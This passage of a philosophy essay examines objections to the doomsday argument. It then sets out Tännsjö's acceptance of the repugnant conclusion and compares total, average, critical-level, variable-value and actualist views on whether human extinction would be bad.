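Bostrom resists the argument by questioning whether the people of the distant future belong in our reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he argues that you know not only which person you are but also which moment of that person's life you are in, and that the reference class may differ from one moment to another. The doomsday argument works only if moments in the lives of our remote descendants belong to the same class as your present one. Those descendants may have different beliefs and concerns, and their minds may run on something other than brains. If you leave their moments out of the class, Doom Soon and Doom Delayed may contain the same number of its members, and then your birth rank favours neither.

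Bostrom thinks leaving them out is optional, because reasonable people can choose different reference classes. In his view, an argument is scientifically rigorous only if it works for all the classes they might choose. For example, in a large enough universe, chance may produce vast numbers of observers with false memories and measurements, though they would be a tiny minority of all observers. Almost any reference class supports the conclusion that we are not among them. The doomsday argument works only with a very inclusive class, so Bostrom calls it "non-compelling". It is stronger against the hypothesis that vast numbers of people very like us will exist than against the hypothesis that humanity will survive in some altered form.

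Matthew Adelstein, in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), finds this escape "strangely parochial". If you think a short future and a long one are equally likely, and only the short one guarantees that you live early, then living early is evidence for the short one. He imagines a world that will have a long future unless a device destroys it, which will happen only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. With the totals of the worked example, someone who rejects the self-indication assumption should be about 95 per cent sure that the number will be 47. Bostrom can avoid this by saying that you could never have thought you were one of the distant people, so both futures guarantee that you live early. That is plausible if those people have minds utterly unlike ours, but much less so if they would merely be born later.

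Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference, provided it is at least as large as the population in question. In their view, a sample from *Homo sapiens* is evidence about the size of the species, while a sample from the whole genus *Homo* is also evidence about the species' share of the genus, and the two analyses are consistent. They would reject Bostrom's narrow class as too small for a question about all future humans. But his example of the two million civilisations counts against their view, because a prior of 5 per cent rises to 98 per cent if you count only humans but stays at 5 per cent if you count everyone in those civilisations.

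### Objections that cannot be combined

Olum, Kopf and colleagues, and Sober all conclude that a birth rank of 60 billion shows only that there will be at least 60 billion people. Bostrom accepts that a reasonable person could think so too. On any of these views, someone who started with Leslie's initial estimate of 5 per cent may keep it.

But their reasons conflict. Olum's cancellation relies on the same random-sample premise that Sober calls false. Bostrom defends that premise for many other purposes and considers the self-indication assumption close to absurd, while Adelstein thinks only that assumption can avoid the doomsday argument. A critic therefore cannot simply combine these objections. Tännsjö's verdict of "not convincing" is compatible with any of them but does not commit him to a particular one.

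## Tännsjö's second criticism and the repugnant conclusion

Tännsjö's second criticism is that Leslie neglected the repugnant conclusion. This criticism concerns why extinction would be bad, not how likely it is, so it would matter even if the doomsday argument were sound. Tännsjö does not elaborate in the abstract, and the criticism is easy to misread. Many philosophers use the conclusion as an objection to any theory that implies it, but Tännsjö accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, which he co-wrote, lists a 1992 paper of his among the defences of the conclusion, and he cites that paper in the notice. He probably meant that Leslie had failed to address the conclusion, not that it refuted him.

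Leslie almost certainly knew of the repugnant conclusion, since he had commented on a full draft of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book in which Parfit named it.

By 1996 Leslie had been defending survival for years. In *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983) he argued that the Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if everything on it had died. Some opponents thought the absence of life could not be sad, because nobody would be there to be sad about it. Others thought it would be an improvement, because living can be nasty. Leslie was still worried about such views in *The End of the World*. In a line that Knutsson (2016) quotes, he complains that dozens of professional philosophers see "no moral call" to preserve humanity.

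Tännsjö argues against the same opponents, which may help explain his sympathy with the book. In *Who Cares?* (2021), a paper on climate change and the future of humanity, he recalls that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright dismissed human extinction as a "pipa snus", a trifle, since nobody would be left to lament it. Tännsjö replies to those who think life is mostly miserable that evolution has probably made most people moderately happy, because happiness makes them want to go on living.

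### From happy lives to the repugnant conclusion

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, count Leslie among the writers for whom the lives that extinction would prevent vastly outweigh its other bad effects. Anyone who argues this way needs to know how much each life adds. The simplest answer is the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of the well-being in them. As *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, explains, you can find the sum by multiplying the number of people by their average well-being. Compare ten billion people at a level of 100 with two trillion at a level of 1, where 0 marks a life that is just not worth living:

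10 billion × 100 = 1 trillion

2 trillion × 1 = 2 trillion

The total view ranks the second population higher, and this is the repugnant conclusion. A large enough population will always produce a bigger sum, however good the lives in the smaller one and however slight the value of each life in the larger one. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the well-being of the badly off, has the same implication, because its weighted sum also grows without limit as people are added.

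A long future could contain the large population that the repugnant conclusion requires. If ten billion people were alive at any time, each living for 80 years at a well-being level of 1, then after about 8,000 years their combined well-being would exceed that of a single generation of the same size at level 100. In Bostrom's worked example, Doom Delayed has roughly 1,400 times as many people still to come as Doom Soon. On the total view, Doom Delayed would therefore be better even if its future lives were only a thousandth as good. If Leslie's case rests on the happy lives that extinction prevents, he needed either to accept such comparisons or to explain why those lives do not add up in this way.

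### Tännsjö's case for accepting it

Tännsjö argued that the repugnant conclusion is true in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), five years after the notice. His main argument, which he restated in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), goes from a small, very happy population to an enormous one by steps that each look like an improvement.

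Suppose that ten billion people each have a well-being of 100. We raise them to 101 and add ten billion others at 50, so the first group gains and the newcomers are glad to be alive. We then bring everybody to 76. The better-off lose 25 each and the worse-off gain 26, so both equality and total well-being increase. Next, we add twenty billion people at 40 to the twenty billion at 76 and bring everybody to 59, so the better-off lose 17 each and the worse-off gain 19. If we continue in this way, we end up with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If each step made things better, the last population is better than the first.

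An egalitarian might object to adding people who are worse off than the rest. Tännsjö replies that the added people have no complaint, because they would otherwise not have existed. Stuart Rachels resists the argument by denying that "better than" is transitive, so that a series of improvements need not end in something better than its starting point. Tännsjö thinks this denial is unacceptable for anyone who holds that one outcome is better than another because it contains more value. Someone who doubts that value comes in amounts won't be persuaded by this reply. But denying transitivity may not help much, since Gustaf Arrhenius has reconstructed the argument without assuming it. His version concerns what one ought to choose, and it implies that every available choice is wrong.

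Tännsjö also tries to explain away the feeling that the conclusion is repugnant. He thinks it comes partly from people asking themselves which world they would rather live in. He considers this the wrong question, and says that people who ask it forget they would probably not exist in the smaller world. If two trillion possible people had an equal chance of being among the ten billion in the smaller world, each would have a 1 in 200 chance of a life at 100, worth 0.5 on average. In the larger world, each would be certain of a life at 1. Two of Tännsjö's critics called such probabilities arbitrary. He replied that, even so, we should not be asking which world we would like to live in.

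In his 2021 paper, Tännsjö asks us to choose between a happy ending for humanity, with ten billion happy people and nobody after them, and an indefinite continuation at a level where life is just worth living. His intuition is that we should choose continuation, as long as the sum of happiness increases. Many people will agree, but the example does not isolate the value of the sum, because continuation may itself attract them. If all the extra people lived at once and then died out, the total view would still rank that outcome above the happy ten billion, even though humanity would not continue. Tännsjö notices part of the problem in a footnote, where he says that some readers may just want the world to stay populated, however good or bad the lives in it. A year earlier he was more cautious, suggesting that anyone who finds the larger world intuitively better has probably derived that intuition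 from a theory, and that it is therefore no evidence for the theory.

### Are ordinary lives barely worth living?

Tännsjö also tries to make the larger world seem less bleak by suggesting that its inhabitants might live much as people in rich countries do now. He imagines ten billion blue whales, never hungry or worried, who each accumulate 1,000 units of happiness over eighty years. He compares them with billions upon billions of people who sleep for a third of their lives, are depressed for another third, are quite happy for the rest and end up at +1. He thinks it is not obvious that the whales' world is better.

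Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, doubts that ordinary lives are so close to zero. He imagines a man who loses an arm, gives up golf and tennis, and finds that chess and darts don't make up for them. The man's life is much worse but still worth living, so it must have started well above zero. Tännsjö had answered such cases by reporting that members of a disabled people's organisation told him their lives were no worse once they had adapted. Petersen accepts that this is often true, but he taught philosophy to mentally ill people for a year, and all those he talked to thought their lives were significantly worse than before their illness and still worth living.

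Petersen also points out that "barely worth living" is ambiguous. It may mean that each day is slightly good, in which case a long life could contain a lot of well-being. At +1 a day, eighty years would add up to about 29,000. Or it may mean that the whole life adds up to slightly more than nothing, as in a life that is neutral except for a single pleasant moment. Hardly anyone would say that ordinary life is like this, yet the total view implies that enough of these lives would be better than ten billion excellent ones.

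Even if our lives were barely worth living, we would learn only how the people in the larger world compare with us, whereas the repugnant conclusion is about how they compare with people whose lives are excellent. Tännsjö replies that if ordinary lives are near the bottom of the scale, we cannot imagine excellent ones well enough to make the comparison. Petersen answers that philosophers routinely test moral principles against cases that are merely logically possible.

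But Petersen does not think the smaller population is obviously better. He asks whether you would rather give your 70-year-old father a drug that made him very happy for another fifty years, or have a child whose life would be as good as your own. He doesn't find this choice obvious, nor the choice between making everyone alive much happier and adding many more people like us.

Petersen's objections make the repugnant conclusion harder to accept, but he offers no theory that lets us reject it while still caring about extinction. The step-by-step argument also does not depend on how good ordinary lives are.

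Tännsjö's low estimate of ordinary lives causes a different problem for his case. In 2020 he allowed that many of them may not be worth living. If two trillion future people had a welfare level of −1 instead of +1, the total would be −2 trillion, and the total view would favour extinction. The closer ordinary lives are to zero, the smaller the drop in welfare that would turn his argument for survival into an argument against it.

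### Theories that avoid the conclusion

Parfit wanted to reject both the repugnant conclusion and indifference to extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the second war would end human history. Parfit (2017) still thought principles were "deeply mistaken" if they implied that ending history would be no worse. Tännsjö agrees about the wars but thinks only a total view can explain why. He writes that rejecting the repugnant conclusion without becoming indifferent to extinction has proved "extremely difficult (I would say, impossible)".

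The obvious alternative is to rank populations by average well-being, which puts ten billion people at 100 above two trillion at 1. But if one person exists at −100, adding a million people at −99 raises the average, so the average view implies that adding them is an improvement. Tännsjö calls this absurd. The average view also supports Leslie's case poorly, because it implies that a long and happy future would make history worse if the people in it were slightly less happy than those who had already lived.

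A critical-level view counts a life as a gain only if it is above some positive level. If the level is +7, a life at +6 counts as −1, so no number of such lives can outweigh ten billion excellent ones. But a life of torture at −93 counts as −100, so creating it would be better than creating 101 people at +6, all of them glad to be alive. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion. If lives between 0 and +7 count as zero instead, ten billion people at +6 are no better than ten billion at +1, and Tännsjö finds that just as hard to believe.

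Despite these serious problems, a critical-level view can still treat extinction as a loss. If the critical level is +7, a future full of people at +50 would be well worth having. Tännsjö's "impossible" is therefore too strong, although something like the repugnant conclusion returns higher up the scale. Ten billion people at +100 would count for 930 billion, so slightly more than 930 billion people at +8 would be better. The view also fits poorly with Tännsjö's belief that most people are only just above zero, because it could then make their survival worthless or even harmful.

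On variable-value views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes and Tännsjö's 2021 paper leaves out, each extra happy life adds less value than the one before. The total can then approach a limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... approaches 2. Ten billion excellent lives can therefore outweigh any number of lives barely worth living, and extinction can still be bad. But if miserable lives keep their full weight, a good population becomes bad when it is copied enough times, even if it has only one miserable person for every million very happy people.

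Parfit hoped to avoid the repugnant conclusion by appealing to quality. If the move to the larger world meant losing Mozart and keeping only "muzak and potatoes", perhaps no number of extra lives could make up for the loss. Tännsjö replies that this argument concerns the best things in life, not the number of people, because those things might survive in the larger world but be thinly spread. Parfit granted that the conclusion would then be "less repugnant". He also saw that quality declines fairly smoothly from Mozart through Haydn to muzak, which makes it hard to find a point at which quantity stops compensating for quality.

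### Indifference to extinction

Of the views that permit extinction, Tännsjö mainly criticizes actualism, which holds that only people who exist at some time in the actual world count. He first objects that, on this view, God would have done nothing wrong by creating nobody, but he admits that this nearly assumes what he wants to prove. He puts more weight on a second objection, that actualism allows us to create people whose lives are barely worth living when we could have created the same number of other people with wonderful lives.

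His last objection is a paradox. Suppose you must create either A or B, who would be equally miserable. If you create A, A's misery counts and B's does not, because B never exists, so you should have created B. If you create B, the same reasoning shows that you should have created A, so what you ought to have done depends on what you did.

Roberts (2025) defends a kind of indifference that avoids this paradox in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*. She is responding to Jeff McMahan, who believes that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes and tries to explain why. McMahan uses Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. In Roberts's version, if everyone takes the pill, existing people's wellbeing rises from 8 to 10, but a great many people who would have had a wellbeing of 10 never exist. McMahan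 argues that if taking the pill makes things worse, it must be because those people never exist.

Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, but she denies that their absence therefore makes the world worse. In her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. A child hit by a car suffers a loss of this kind, but if a child is never conceived, the happiness they would have had does not count against that outcome. On this view, other things being equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival.

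The paradox disappears because A's misery counts against the outcome in which A exists, and B's against the outcome in which B exists, whichever outcome you bring about. But Tännsjö's objection about wonderful lives still seems to apply. If the less happy population contains none of the people who would have had wonderful lives, and its members could not have been better off, none of them suffers a loss that counts.

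McMahan's own objection concerns a distant planet that we could populate with many happy people (at +10) and far fewer miserable ones (at −10). If the happy people's happiness cannot count in favour of creating them, the others' misery seems to make populating the planet wrong. Roberts ranks the populated planet below an empty one, but she replies that populating it is still permissible because each possible person would have a good chance of a good life, much as a parent may take a risk that will probably help a child greatly.

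Roberts chooses indifference to extinction over the repugnant conclusion, so she does not defeat the claim that one must choose between them. But she weakens Tännsjö's case against indifference, since his paradox works only against actualism, which she also rejects. McMahan ends with a similar dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, so is the reason to prevent extinction, and if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

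Someone who values humanity for a reason other than the number of happy lives need not accept either option. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes philosophers who think humanity itself is valuable and that we should conserve it. They can regret extinction without preferring two trillion poor lives to ten billion excellent ones.

Tännsjö denies that a species has any value of its own. He imagines being the last human, about to be replaced by beings who are more intelligent, happier and need fewer resources, and he sees nothing to regret. He seems to have thought something similar in 1997. In a draft of the ethics paper that cites the notice, Knutsson (2017) compares one page of the notice with a 2016 newspaper article in which Tännsjö welcomes the replacement of humans by wiser and happier successors. Anyone who would mourn humanity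 even in that case has a reason to prevent extinction that does not involve adding up lives. But Leslie did not mainly rely on that reason, if Beard and Kaczmarek are right about him.
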